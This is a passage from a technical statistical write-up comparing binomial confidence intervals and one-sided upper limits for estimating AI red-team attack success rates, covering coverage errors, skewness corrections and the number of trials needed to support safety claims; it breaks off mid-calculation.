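A two-sided Wilson interval contains the true rate when *Z* lies between −*z* and *z*. The probability of this is $P(Z\le z)$ minus $P(Z\le -z)$, apart from a detail about the endpoints. The skewness term depends on $z^2$, so it is the same at both ends and cancels in the subtraction. Skewness therefore shifts probability from one tail to the other, and changes the total outside the interval only by an amount of order 1/*n*.

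An upper limit has only one end, so there is nothing to cancel the error. A Wilson upper limit is too low when *Z* falls below −*z*. If γ is again the skewness of *X*/*n*, and α is the nominal chance of a miss, the actual chance is about

$$\alpha-\gamma\,\frac{z^2-1}{6}\,\phi(z),$$

ignoring rounding. For true rates below one half, the Wilson upper limit is therefore too cautious at the usual confidence levels.

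The Wald limit uses the studentized estimate *T*, which is approximately $Z-\gamma Z^2/2$. *T* is below −*z* when *Z* is below about $-z+\gamma z^2/2$, a boundary closer to the centre of the distribution. Putting this boundary into the expansion gives a chance of about

$$\alpha+\gamma\,\frac{2z^2+1}{6}\,\phi(z)$$

that the Wald upper limit is too low. The error is in the opposite direction from Wilson's and, for a one-sided 95% limit, almost four times as large. With thirty trials and a true rate of 25%, the formulas predict that the Wald limit will be too low 7.3% of the time and the Wilson limit 4.4%, before rounding adds or subtracts up to 2.2 points.

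Exact results for 100 trials at a true rate of 10% show the imbalance. The two-sided 95% Wald interval lies wholly below the true rate 5.8% of the time and wholly above it 1.0% of the time. Its 93.2% coverage looks acceptable, but most of its misses make the system seem safer than it is. The Wilson interval has similar coverage, at 93.6%, but lies wholly below the true rate 2.4% of the time and wholly above it 4.0% of the time.

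A two-sided method with good coverage can therefore give poor one-sided limits. Liu and Kott (2009) explain in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* that the errors on the two sides offset each other. They compared ten methods at thirty trials and found that Wilson limits are less biased than Wald limits and in the opposite direction, as the formulas predict. They were partly motivated by insurance claim audits, where an auditor can check only a small sample and wants an upper limit on the proportion underpaid.

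Brown and colleagues likewise note that rounding is the main source of error in two-sided intervals, while skewness can be the larger source in one-sided intervals. For the 95% Wald upper limit, according to the formulas, the skewness error is larger than the greatest possible rounding error when the true rate is below about 27%, whatever the number of trials. In *Interval Estimation in Exponential Families*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2003) studied a family of distributions that includes the binomial and several continuous ones. They found that the Wald interval also performs poorly in continuous cases, where there are no whole-number counts.

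### Why an unbiased estimate is the wrong centre

Even after the first-order skewness errors cancel, the two-sided Wald interval contains the true rate too seldom. Taking the expansion one order further splits its coverage into the nominal level, a rounding part that oscillates around zero, and a steady part that is always negative. By direct calculation, the steady part is

$$-\frac{z\,\phi(z)}{n}\left[\frac{5z^2+3}{6}+\frac{(2z^4+z^2+3)(1-2p)^2}{18\,p(1-p)}\right].$$

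The first term in the brackets remains even when *p* is one half, where there is no skewness. The estimated standard error is greatest when the observed rate is 50%, so when *p* is one half, every other result gives an interval that is slightly too short. The second term, divided by *n*, is proportional to the square of the skewness, and it dominates when successes are rare.

For a 95% interval and thirty trials, the steady part lowers coverage by 1.4 percentage points at a true rate of 50%, 2.4 at 25% and 14.6 at 5%. At 5%, about nine-tenths of the loss comes from skewness. The exact coverage at that rate is 78.2%, close to the 80.4% predicted from the steady part alone.

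Much of the loss of coverage arises because the interval is centred on *X*/*n*, even though *X*/*n* is an unbiased estimate. When the true rate is below one half, low estimates have shorter intervals than high ones. Intervals around low estimates need to extend further up, while those around high estimates extend further down than necessary. Moving every interval upwards therefore gains more coverage at low estimates than it loses at high ones.

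The Wilson interval already makes such a move. To see what the change of centre achieves on its own, one can keep the Wald width and use Wilson's midpoint:

$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With thirty trials, this changes the steady part from −2.4 to +1.1 points at a true rate of 25%, and from −14.6 to −3.6 points at 5%. Exact coverage at 25% rises from 94.1% to 96.8%.

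At a true rate of 5%, however, recentring lowers the exact coverage from 78% to 72%. With no successes, the estimated standard error is still zero, so the interval moves from a single point at 0% to a single point at 5.7%, which also misses the true rate. With four or five successes, recentring makes the interval start above 5%, so it misses there too. An interval for rare events therefore needs a better width as well as a better centre.

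The full Wilson interval has both. By the same calculation, its steady part is only +1.2 points for thirty trials at 5%. In their 2002 paper on expansions, Brown and colleagues found that the coverages of the Wilson, Jeffreys and likelihood-ratio intervals fluctuate around the nominal value. (The likelihood-ratio interval contains the rates whose likelihood is not too far below the maximum.) These results are for two-sided coverage, though, and the Wilson interval still has unequal errors at its two ends.

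### Hall's shift

In 1982 the statistician Peter Hall proposed moving the Wald limits by just enough to cancel the one-sided skewness error. Suppose the upper limit moves up by $c(1-2\hat p)/n$. In units of the standard error this is about $c\gamma$, so the chance that the limit is too low falls by about $c\gamma\,\phi(z)$. The excess to be removed is $\gamma\,\phi(z)(2z^2+1)/6$, so the right choice is

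$$c=\frac{2z^2+1}{6}=\frac{z^2}{3}+\frac16.$$

Hall's upper limit is therefore

$$U_{\text{Hall}}=\hat p+\left(\frac{z^2}{3}+\frac16\right)\frac{1-2\hat p}{n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The lower limit moves in the same direction by the same amount. For a one-sided 95% limit, *z* is 1.645 and *c* is 1.07, so for rare events the shift is equivalent to roughly one extra success. One success in thirty trials gives a Hall upper limit of 12.0%, compared with 8.7% for Wald. Moving to Wilson's midpoint corresponds to a larger *c* of $z^2/2$, or 1.35. This shift is too large, which is why the Wilson upper limit is too cautious.

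When *z* is zero, the limit should be too low half the time. Hall's formula then gives $\hat p+(1-2\hat p)/(6n)$, the median-corrected estimate of the attack success rate.

The Jeffreys limit contains the same shift, although it comes from a Bayesian argument. The mean of the Jeffreys posterior is about $(1-2\hat p)/(2n)$ above *X*/*n*, and its skewness is about twice the estimated skewness of *X*/*n*. That skewness raises the upper quantile by a further $(1-2\hat p)(z^2-1)/(3n)$. The two amounts add up to exactly Hall's shift, so the Jeffreys limit and Hall's limit differ only in smaller terms.

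The lecture notes *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds* derive the general version of this correction for the mean of continuous data. The author simulated 160,000 samples of 20 observations each from a strongly skewed distribution and calculated 90% lower limits. The corrected limits had coverage somewhat closer to 90% than the Wald limits did. For continuous data, the correction reduces the coverage error from order $1/\sqrt n$ to order 1/*n*. For counts, it removes the part of the $1/\sqrt n$ error due to skewness but not the part due to rounding.

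### Cai's and Kott and Liu's refinements

Hall's limit still uses the Wald standard error, which is zero when no attack succeeds. The limit then equals the shift alone, which is 3.6% for thirty trials, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%.

Tony Cai's method of 2005 also removes the steady error of order 1/*n*. With $h=z^2/3+1/6$, the upper limit is

$$U_{\text{Cai}}=\frac{X+h}{n+2h}+\frac{z}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{k_1\hat p(1-\hat p)+k_2}{n}},$$

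$$k_1=-\frac{13z^2+17}{18},\qquad k_2=\frac{2z^2+7}{36}.$$

The centre is the observed rate after adding *h* successes and *h* failures. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ adjust the width so that the steady 1/*n* terms in the one-sided expansion cancel. Since $k_2$ is positive, the width stays above zero even when there are no successes. If all thirty attacks fail, the 95% upper limit is 6.5%.

Phillip Kott and Yan Liu reached a similar result from survey sampling. Kott and Liu (2009), in *One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, developed limits for samples drawn separately from several groups, such as a fixed number of attacks for each type of harm. With a single group, their upper limit is

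$$U_{\text{KL}}=\hat p+\delta+\sqrt{z^2v+\delta^2},$$

where δ is Hall's shift and $v=\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ is the estimated variance.

Kott (2020), in *Better Coverage Intervals for Estimators from a Complex Sample Survey*, explains where this formula comes from. When *X*/*n* is too low, *v* is usually too low as well. The method therefore replaces *v* with $v-b(\hat p-p)$, where $b=(1-2\hat p)/(n-1)$, so that the variance increases if the candidate rate *p* is above the estimate. Solving for the limit now means solving a quadratic equation, as in Wilson's method. The solution has a shift of $z^2b/2$, which also appears inside the square root. The Edgeworth expansion then reduces the shift by $(z^2-1)b/6$, and the difference is almost exactly Hall's shift:

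$$\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac{z^2-1}{6}=\frac{z^2}{3}+\frac16.$$

With no successes, *v* is zero and the limit is 2δ, twice Hall's value.

Kott illustrates the method with data on Swedish municipalities. Among the larger ones, 15% had tax receipts per person above a certain level. Kott considered samples of three clusters from each of seven regional groups, for which the estimated percentage has a skewness of 0.66. Typical one-sided 95% Wald limits would be 17 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which puts the lower limit below zero. The corrected limits would be 10 points below the estimate and 24 points above it.

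The following limits for thirty trials are direct calculations from the formulas.

| Method | One-sided 95% upper limit, no successes | One-sided 95% upper limit, one success |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 8.7% |
| Hall | 3.6% | 12.0% |
| Jeffreys | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Cai | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Kott-Liu | 7.1% | 13.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9.5% | 14.9% |

With one success, the four limits between Wald and Clopper-Pearson are within about one percentage point of each other, but with no successes the highest of the four is almost twice the lowest. The corrections estimate the distribution's skewness from the data, and thirty failures provide little information about it. The usual skewness estimate, $(1-2\hat p)/\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, is undefined when $\hat p = 0$ because its denominator is zero.

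### When few successes are expected

The expansions apply when *p* stays fixed and *n* grows. *On the probability that a binomial variable is at most its expectation* (2020) notes that mathematicians usually state the result for a single distribution, so anyone using it over a range of rates has to check separately that the error stays small throughout. The error does not stay small for rare events, because each term of the series is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$ times the size of the one before, where *np* is the expected number of successes. When *np* is about one, the later terms may not be smaller than the earlier ones.

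At a true rate of 0.5% and thirty trials, the formula for the Wald interval's steady error predicts coverage 153 percentage points below the nominal level, which is impossible.

According to Kott, the corrected limits probably need a skewness below 1 to work well, but this is a conjecture by Kott and Liu. A skewness below 1 requires at least 18 trials at a true rate of 5%, 48 at 2% and 98 at 1%. A red team with 30 trials would meet the condition only if the true rate were above about 3%. Kott also cites a stricter guideline for Wald intervals by the statistician William Cochran, a skewness below 0.2, which would require 427 trials at 5% and 1,176 at 2%.

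A better approximation for rare events lets *p* fall as *n* grows, so that the expected number of successes stays at a fixed value λ. The binomial distribution then approaches the Poisson distribution,

$$P(X=x)\approx e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^x}{x!},$$

which depends only on λ. If developers make a model ten times harder to attack and evaluators respond with ten times as many attacks, the coverage of their interval hardly changes.

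Brown and colleagues (2001) used this limit to test a common textbook rule, which allows the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or in some books 10. In the Poisson limit, the interval contains the true rate when *X* is within $z\sqrt X$ of λ. Solving $(X-\lambda)^2=z^2X$ gives the two boundaries

$$\frac{z^2+2\lambda\pm z\sqrt{z^2+4\lambda}}{2}.$$

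Let *a* and *b* be the whole-number parts of the lower and upper boundaries. Brown and colleagues proved that, as the number of trials grows, the lowest coverage among all rates with at least λ expected successes and failures is at most

$$P(a<\text{Poisson}(\lambda)\le b).$$

For a 95% interval, this bound is 87.0% when λ is 5, 91.3% when it is 7 and 92.6% when it is 10. Under the textbook rule, a supposed 95% interval can therefore miss the true rate at least 13% of the time, even with an unlimited number of trials.

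At λ = 1, a Poisson count is zero 37% of the time, and the Wald interval is then the single point 0%, so its coverage is at most 63%. The paper elsewhere gives the Wald interval's limiting minimum coverage as 86% when at least one success is expected, which therefore cannot be right. Brown and colleagues put the corresponding minimum for the Wilson interval at 92%.

The corrected upper limits have a milder form of the same weakness. When there are many trials and no successes, the 95% limit on the expected number of successes is 1.07 by Hall's method, 2.03 by Cai's and 2.14 by Kott and Liu's. The exact limit is 3.00, as in the rule of three. If the true expected number is just above 1.07, Hall's limit is too low whenever no attack succeeds, which happens in about a third of evaluations.

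## Exact coverage of the usual intervals when successes are rare

With thirty trials there are only 31 possible counts of successes, so we can calculate an interval's coverage exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate.

These sums show that when successes are rare, the 95% Wald interval can miss the true rate more often than it contains it, almost always by being too low. The other standard intervals contain the true rate much more often. When they miss at very low rates, they are usually too high, which makes a system look less safe than it is.

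### The Wald interval at thirty trials

Suppose the true rate is 5%. The table lists the Wald interval for each count and the probability of getting that count.

| Successes in 30 trials | 95% Wald interval | Contains 5%? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | No, too low | 21.5% |
| 1 | −3.1% to 9.8% | Yes | 33.9% |
| 2 | −2.3% to 15.6% | Yes | 25.9% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 20.7% | Yes | 12.7% |
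| 4 | 1.2% to 25.5% | Yes | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% to 30.0% | Yes | 1.2% |
| 6 or more | Starts at 5.7% or higher | No, too high | 0.3% |

The interval contains the true rate for counts from one to five. Their probabilities add up to 78.2%, which is the coverage.

When the true success rate is 2%, the interval contains it if the exercise has one to four successes, so coverage is 45.4%. When the true rate is 1%, the interval contains it if there are one to three successes, and coverage is 26.0%. Nearly all the misses come from exercises with no successes, where the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. The probability of no successes is 54.5% at a true rate of 2% and 74.0% at 1%.

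The Wald interval's coverage therefore cannot exceed the probability of at least one success. If a developer makes a model harder to attack and evaluators still run thirty trials, coverage falls towards zero.

At a higher true rate of 10%, coverage is still only 80.9%, because the interval for one success ends at 9.8%. Across repeated samples, the interval falls entirely below the true rate 18.4% of the time and entirely above it 0.8% of the time.

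### Larger samples and textbook rules

Brown and colleagues found that adding trials can make the Wald interval worse. At a true rate of 20%, its coverage is 94.6% with 30 trials and 92.8% with 98. At 50%, where the binomial distribution is symmetric, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials and 91.9% with 40. A tiny change in the true rate can affect coverage as much. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%.

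The largest drops in coverage occur at low true rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592, recovers to 94.8% by 953 trials, and falls to 85.2% at 954. By direct calculation, the interval with 592 trials lies entirely below the true rate 20.4% of the time and entirely above it only 0.4% of the time.

Raising the nominal confidence level to 99% doesn't fix the Wald interval's low coverage either. With 45 trials or fewer, the 99% interval has coverage below 99% at every true rate. With 20 trials, its coverage averages 88.3% over all true rates from 0% to 100%.

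Textbooks try to address this by restricting when the interval may be used. Brown and colleagues collected six such rules from eleven popular texts. One rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. A test with 100 trials and a true rate of 5% just meets it, but direct calculation gives a coverage of 87.7%, with 11.8% of the intervals entirely below the true rate. Requiring ten of each is safer but not reliable. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, the expected number of each is 20, yet the coverage is only 91.9%.

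An evaluator cannot check these conditions, because the expected number of successes depends on the unknown rate. Some textbooks substitute the observed numbers. Brown and colleagues also reject this, because coverage is an average over all the counts that could have occurred, and a rule based on the observed count gives no information about that average. In a red-team exercise with thirty trials, the five-success rule holds only if the true rate is at least 16.7%.

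### How the other intervals compare

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, because it is simpler and performs about as well. It adds $z^2/2$ successes and the same number of failures, about two of each for a 95% interval, and then applies the Wald formula.

The mid-P interval is a less strict relative of Clopper-Pearson. Its tests count only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme results. The upper end for *x* successes is therefore the rate at which

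$$P(X<x)+\tfrac12P(X=x)=0.025.$$

The table gives the exact coverage of all six methods for thirty trials, by direct calculation.

| 95% interval | True rate 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 26.0% | 45.4% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wilson | 96.4% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Jeffreys | 96.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Mid-P | 96.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | 99.7% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
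| Clopper-Pearson | 99.7% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

Many entries are identical because different intervals often contain the true rate for the same success counts. When the true rate is 2%, for example, every interval except Wald contains it for zero, one or two successes and excludes it for three or more.

When the true success rate is 1%, 2% or 5%, none of these five intervals ever lies entirely below it. After thirty failures, the shortest interval, Jeffreys, extends up to 8.0%, so it contains all three rates. The intervals miss these rates only when the number of successes is unusually high. When the true rate is 10%, the Jeffreys and mid-P intervals both fall below it if there are no successes, which happens 4.2% of the time.

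The Jeffreys interval has low coverage when the true success rate is just above 8.0%. At that rate, a run of thirty failures has a probability of about 8%, and it gives an interval that lies entirely below the true rate. Misses on the other side bring the total coverage down to 89%. Brown and colleagues suggest a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson upper end, 11.6%, when there are no successes. This removes the drop in coverage, and evaluators using the Jeffreys interval for safety claims should adopt it.

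### The Wilson interval close to zero

The Wilson interval has its deepest dip at a lower rate. For one success in thirty trials, it starts at 0.59%. If the true rate is just below that, only an exercise with no successes gives an interval that contains it, so the coverage is

$$(1-0.0059)^{30}=83.7\%.$$

As the number of trials grows, the dip in coverage moves towards a true success rate of zero but stays about as deep, because the expected number of successes at that point stays close to 0.18. Agresti and Coull give a minimum coverage of 83.5% for ten trials, at a true success rate of 1.8%, and 83.8% for a hundred trials, at 0.2%.

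In all of these misses, the interval lies above the true rate. If the true rate is 0.58% and one attack succeeds, the Wilson interval runs from 0.59% to 16.7%. This makes the model look slightly worse than it is, but the upper end does not understate the risk. For someone deciding whether to release a model, 84% coverage of this kind does far less harm than the Wald interval's 78% coverage at a true rate of 5%.

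The dip is also narrow. Agresti and Coull found that, with thirty trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for only 0.6% of possible rates. Red-team results are concentrated at low rates, though, so an evaluator is more likely to encounter the dip than that figure suggests. An evaluator who needs a reliable lower limit can use Brown and colleagues' correction, which reduces the limit to $0.051/n$ for one success, or 0.17% for thirty trials.

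### A claim about three runs

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for testing AI agents that operate apps through the screen. They write that its coverage is close to nominal with as few as three runs, even when the observed success rate is near 0 or 1. In their simulation of three runs, the Wilson interval had about 95% coverage and the Wald interval 25%.

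The simulation measured average coverage over many true rates. In the real test results it was based on, about 68% of the task configurations had no successes and about 32% had only successes. D'Oro and colleagues drew a true rate for each configuration from its Jeffreys posterior, simulated new runs at that rate, and checked whether the interval contained it. By direct calculation, the Wilson interval's average coverage under this scheme is indeed about 95%.

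At a fixed true rate, coverage can be much lower. With three runs, the Wilson interval for one success has a lower limit of 6.1%, so coverage jumps from 82.7% just below that rate to 98.9% just above it. At a true rate of 5%, coverage is 85.7%. D'Oro and colleagues also report near-nominal coverage for a single run, but at a fixed rate, single-run coverage can be as low as 79%.

Average coverage is a suitable measure for a benchmark with thousands of configurations, where nobody relies on any one interval. A red team testing one model against one attack is estimating a single unknown rate, so if its interval misses that rate, good coverage in other configurations doesn't help. In any case, an attack that fails in all three runs gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 56%, which barely narrows down the rate.

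### What guaranteed coverage costs

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee makes the interval wider than the others. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, worked out how much wider. On average, the two-sided interval is longer than the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti-Coull interval by about

$$\frac1n,$$

almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. For thirty trials, that is 3.3 percentage points. At a true rate of 5%, the exact average difference from the Jeffreys interval is 3.1 points, so the formula works well even for such a small sample.

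To get an average length of five percentage points, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 40 more trials than the Jeffreys interval. If the true rate is 5%, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs 329 trials, about one-seventh more than the Jeffreys interval.

For a one-sided upper limit, the exact limit is higher than the Jeffreys limit by an average of only $1/(2n)$ under Thulin's formula, or 1.7 percentage points for thirty trials. The difference is larger when there are very few successes. It is 2.6 points for one success in thirty trials and more than three points for none.

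Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. In a comment on the work of Brown and colleagues, the statisticians Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta favour the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which also guarantees at least its nominal coverage. They found that, with 25 trials, it is shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate is below 10%. Thulin objects that such intervals can behave oddly. For example, the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval need not lie inside the 95% one for the same data.

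The mid-P interval gives up the coverage guarantee to be shorter. Agresti and Coull consider it a reasonable choice, especially when the true rate may be very close to 0 or 1. Thulin points out an error in Brown and colleagues' paper, which calculates the interval's upper end as the average of two Clopper-Pearson limits. For one success in thirty trials, that formula gives an upper end of 14.4%, whereas solving the mid-P equation gives 15.4%.

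The Agresti-Coull interval is the easiest of the reliable methods to calculate by hand. It always contains the Wilson interval, so it is at least as cautious. In the version that adds exactly two successes and two failures, its coverage never falls below 92% for samples of more than ten. However, the interval can be long. After thirty failures and no successes, the upper end of the standard Agresti-Coull interval is 13.5%, above even the Clopper-Pearson value of 11.6%.

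### Guaranteed or average coverage

Whether the extra width is worthwhile depends on what "95%" should mean. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use confidence intervals take it to mean average performance over many problems, so they averaged the coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%. With thirty trials, the averages were 87.5% for Wald, 95.2% for Wilson, 95.8% for mid-P and 97.3% for Clopper-Pearson. Wilson's coverage was closer to 95% than Clopper-Pearson's at nearly 98% of the possible rates.

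Brown and colleagues agree. They argue that it would be inconsistent to demand a strict minimum coverage here, since most statistical models are only approximately true and many modern methods have only approximate coverage.

George Casella replied in his comment on their paper that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta compare the choice to hiring a fortune teller, where people would prefer one who does better than promised to one who does worse. Thulin adds that the binomial model is unusual because an analyst can often be sure that it describes the data correctly. A guarantee based on it can then hold in practice.

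Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, argues that averages hide poor performance at true rates near 0 and 1. He simulated 1,000 samples for every combination of 1 to 100 trials and true rates from 1% to 99% in steps of 1%. The 95% Wald interval had at least 95% coverage in 14% of the combinations, the Wilson interval in 61%, and the interval that adds two successes and two failures in 75%.

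Kahouadji concludes that the last interval is the best of the three. But under his test, an interval fails even if its coverage is just below 95%, and it can pass however wide it is. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which he left out, would have passed in every combination if he had calculated the coverage exactly. Simulation also adds noise, so a method whose true coverage is exactly 95% would fail his test about half the time.

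The case for guaranteed minimum coverage is stronger when a safety claim concerns one model. That model has one attack success rate, and good coverage at rates of 40% or 70% doesn't help if the real rate is 8%. Thulin notes that low coverage usually occurs near 0 and 1 and suggests that analysts interested in other rates may ignore it, but red-team evaluators mostly work near 0. For rates between 1% and 99%, Thulin found that the minimum coverage with 250 trials was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull.

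Raising the confidence level of an approximate interval until it has no undercoverage is inefficient. In one of Thulin's examples, the Jeffreys interval adjusted this way needed 186 more trials than the Clopper-Pearson interval to reach the same length.

Brown and colleagues' recommendation also concerns two-sided intervals. In their reply to the comments, they say that an interval may need to be accurate at each end separately if people will read its limits in a one-sided way. The Jeffreys interval, unlike the Wald and Wilson intervals, has this accuracy in large samples, and they believe that the mid-P interval does too. This large-sample property gives little assurance when the evaluator has seen no successes.

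### When no attack succeeds

When all thirty attempts fail, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which solves $(1-u)^{30}=0.025$, is 11.6%. The two-sided limit is higher because the method allows half of the 5% error for the lower end, even though that end is zero and cannot exceed the true rate.

An evaluator should choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided upper limit before the trials begin. Reporting the two-sided interval when some attacks succeed, but the lower one-sided limit when none do, allows 5% error at one end and up to 2.5% at the other. By direct calculation, coverage is then only 93% if the true rate is just above 9.5%.

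The rule of three comes from taking logarithms of the one-sided equation, $(1-u)^n=0.05$:

$$-n\ln(1-u)=-\ln 0.05=2.996.$$

When *u* is small, $-\ln(1-u)$ is only slightly larger than *u*, so *u* is slightly less than $3/n$. The approximation is always cautious because it overestimates the upper limit. With 30 trials it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and with 300 trials the error is less than 0.01 percentage points. For the upper limit of a two-sided interval, Agresti and Coull give $3.69/n$ instead.

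No method that guarantees 95% one-sided coverage can give an upper limit below 9.5% after thirty failures in thirty trials. Suppose a method gave 8%. If the true rate were 8.1%, thirty failures would occur with probability 7.9%, so the limit would be too low more often than the 5% allowed. The table applies this test to each method's own limit. It shows the probability of thirty failures if the true rate is just above the limit, which is how often the method would give false reassurance from an exercise without a success.

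| Method | Top of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of thirty failures just above it | One-sided 95% limit | Chance of thirty failures just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | Almost 100% | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Jeffreys | 8.0% | 8% | 6.2% | 15% |
| Mid-P | 9.5% | 5% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Wilson | 11.4% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 11.6% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Agresti-Coull | 13.5% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 4.4% |

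The one-sided Jeffreys limit has a nominal 5% risk of error, but at a true rate just above 6.2% the risk is about 15%. The Wilson limit is too cautious once rounding errors average out, but it can also miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Of the six limits, only Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull keep the risk of error from zero successes within 5%.

### How many trials a claim needs

Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, works out how many failures in a row a claim needs. To support the claim that *p* is at most ε with 95% confidence, their number must satisfy

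$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes 299 trials without a success. With 298, the upper limit is just above 1%. The Wald interval also needs at least 299 trials for its coverage at a true rate of 1% to reach 95%, because that requires a 95% chance of at least one success.

Even one success means that many more trials are needed to support the claim. The table gives the smallest number of trials for which the exact one-sided 95% limit is no higher than the target.

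| Upper limit to support | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Thirty trials can therefore support a limit of 10%, but only if every attack fails. Supporting 0.1% would take 2,995 failures in a row.

These trial counts are enough only if the results turn out well, and a model whose true rate is below the target may still fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, there is only a 22% chance of seeing no successes in 299 trials. The chance of passing rises to 32% with 473 trials and one success allowed, and to 39% with 628 trials and two allowed. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 299-trial test 74% of the time.

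The evaluator must fix the plan in advance. Suppose a team runs 299 trials, sees one success, and then decides to continue to 473, hoping to see no more. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly claiming that it is lower is 5.0% at the first stage plus 2.6% at the second, or 7.6% in total. Chang notes that limits for a fixed number of trials are not valid if the stopping point depends on the results. Such a team would need a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true rate.

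## Exact coverage of bias-corrected and skewness-corrected intervals

When one to three attacks in thirty succeed, correcting for skewness makes an upper limit much more reliable. When none succeed, the data contain almost no information about skewness, and every corrected limit is lower than the exact one. Correcting the estimate's bias helps even less, because it moves the centre of the interval without determining its width. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, shrink to the single point 0% when there are no successes.

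### Upper limits with a skewness correction

Liu and Kott calculated the exact coverage of ten one-sided 95% limits for samples of thirty, at 999 true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. They plotted only lower limits, but swapping successes and failures turns a lower limit into an upper one. If a model resists at least 93% of attacks, then at most 7% succeed. Their results for lower limits at rates above 80% therefore apply to upper limits at attack success rates below 20%.

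Liu and Kott found that the Hall, Cai, Kott-Liu, Jeffreys and mid-P limits all had good coverage for true rates between 20% and 80%. They preferred Cai, Kott-Liu and mid-P for rates below 20%. The Hall and Jeffreys limits had large drops in coverage near 0% and 100%. The Clopper-Pearson limits were on average much further from the true rate. Samples of 20, 60 and 120 gave similar results.

When no attack succeeds, Liu and Kott replaced the Wald and mid-P limits with Clopper-Pearson limits. This removes the worst failures of both methods and makes them look better in the comparison. With the replacement, the Wald upper limit is 9.5% if all thirty attacks fail but 8.8% if one succeeds, so the model looks safer after one successful attack than after none.

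### After thirty failures

The table gives each method's own limit, with no replacement applied. It also shows the coverage if the true rate is just above that limit, and how many consecutive failed attacks the method needs to support a limit of 1%. All figures are direct calculations.

| Method | One-sided 95% upper limit, 0 in 30 | Coverage just above the limit | Failures in a row for a 1% limit |
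|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | Close to 0% | 1 |
| Hall | 3.6% | 66.3% | 107 |
| Jeffreys | 6.2% | 85.1% | 191 |
| Cai | 6.5% | 86.9% | 203 |
| Kott-Liu | 7.1% | 89.1% | 214 |
| Wilson | 8.3% | 92.5% | 268 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9.5% | 95.0% | 299 |

If the true rate is just above the limit *u* for no successes, each method misses it only when all thirty attacks fail, so the coverage is

$$1-(1-u)^{30}.$$

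Suppose a developer has promised an attack success rate below 5%. Under Hall's method, thirty failed attacks in thirty trials would support that promise. But if the true rate were exactly 5%, this result would occur 21% of the time, so Hall's coverage at that rate is 79%, no better than Wald's. The Jeffreys, Cai, Kott-Liu, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits all have 100% coverage at 5%. At a true rate of 10%, every method in the table except Wald has 95.8% coverage, because each excludes that rate only when no attack succeeds.

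Liu and Kott report minimum coverages of 88% for Cai and 90.1% for Kott-Liu, about one percentage point higher than the figures in the table. They calculated coverage only at success rates 0.1 percentage points apart, so they could have missed the exact minimums, but this explains little of the gap. Direct calculation at the nearest rates they used, 6.6% and 7.2%, gives 87.1% and 89.4%. The rest of the gap is unexplained, but by either calculation the minimum coverage of both methods is well below 95%.

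As a simple remedy, Liu and Kott suggest never letting an upper limit fall below the Clopper-Pearson limit for no successes, which is 9.5% with thirty trials. Each corrected limit then has 100% coverage at true rates up to 9.5%, and its value for one success doesn't change. The lowest coverage at true rates up to 20% becomes 92% for Kott-Liu, 90% for Cai and 89% for Hall.

### Intervals centred on Firth's estimate

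Firth's adjustment turns no successes in thirty trials into an estimated attack success rate of 1.6%, so the standard error is no longer zero. This alone may not repair the Wald interval, because the width depends heavily on how the evaluator builds the interval around that estimate.

On the probability scale, the Wald interval takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of 1.6% and ends at 6.1%. On the log-odds scale, the same recipe gives a standard error of 1.45 around an estimate of −4.11. Converting the upper end back to a probability gives

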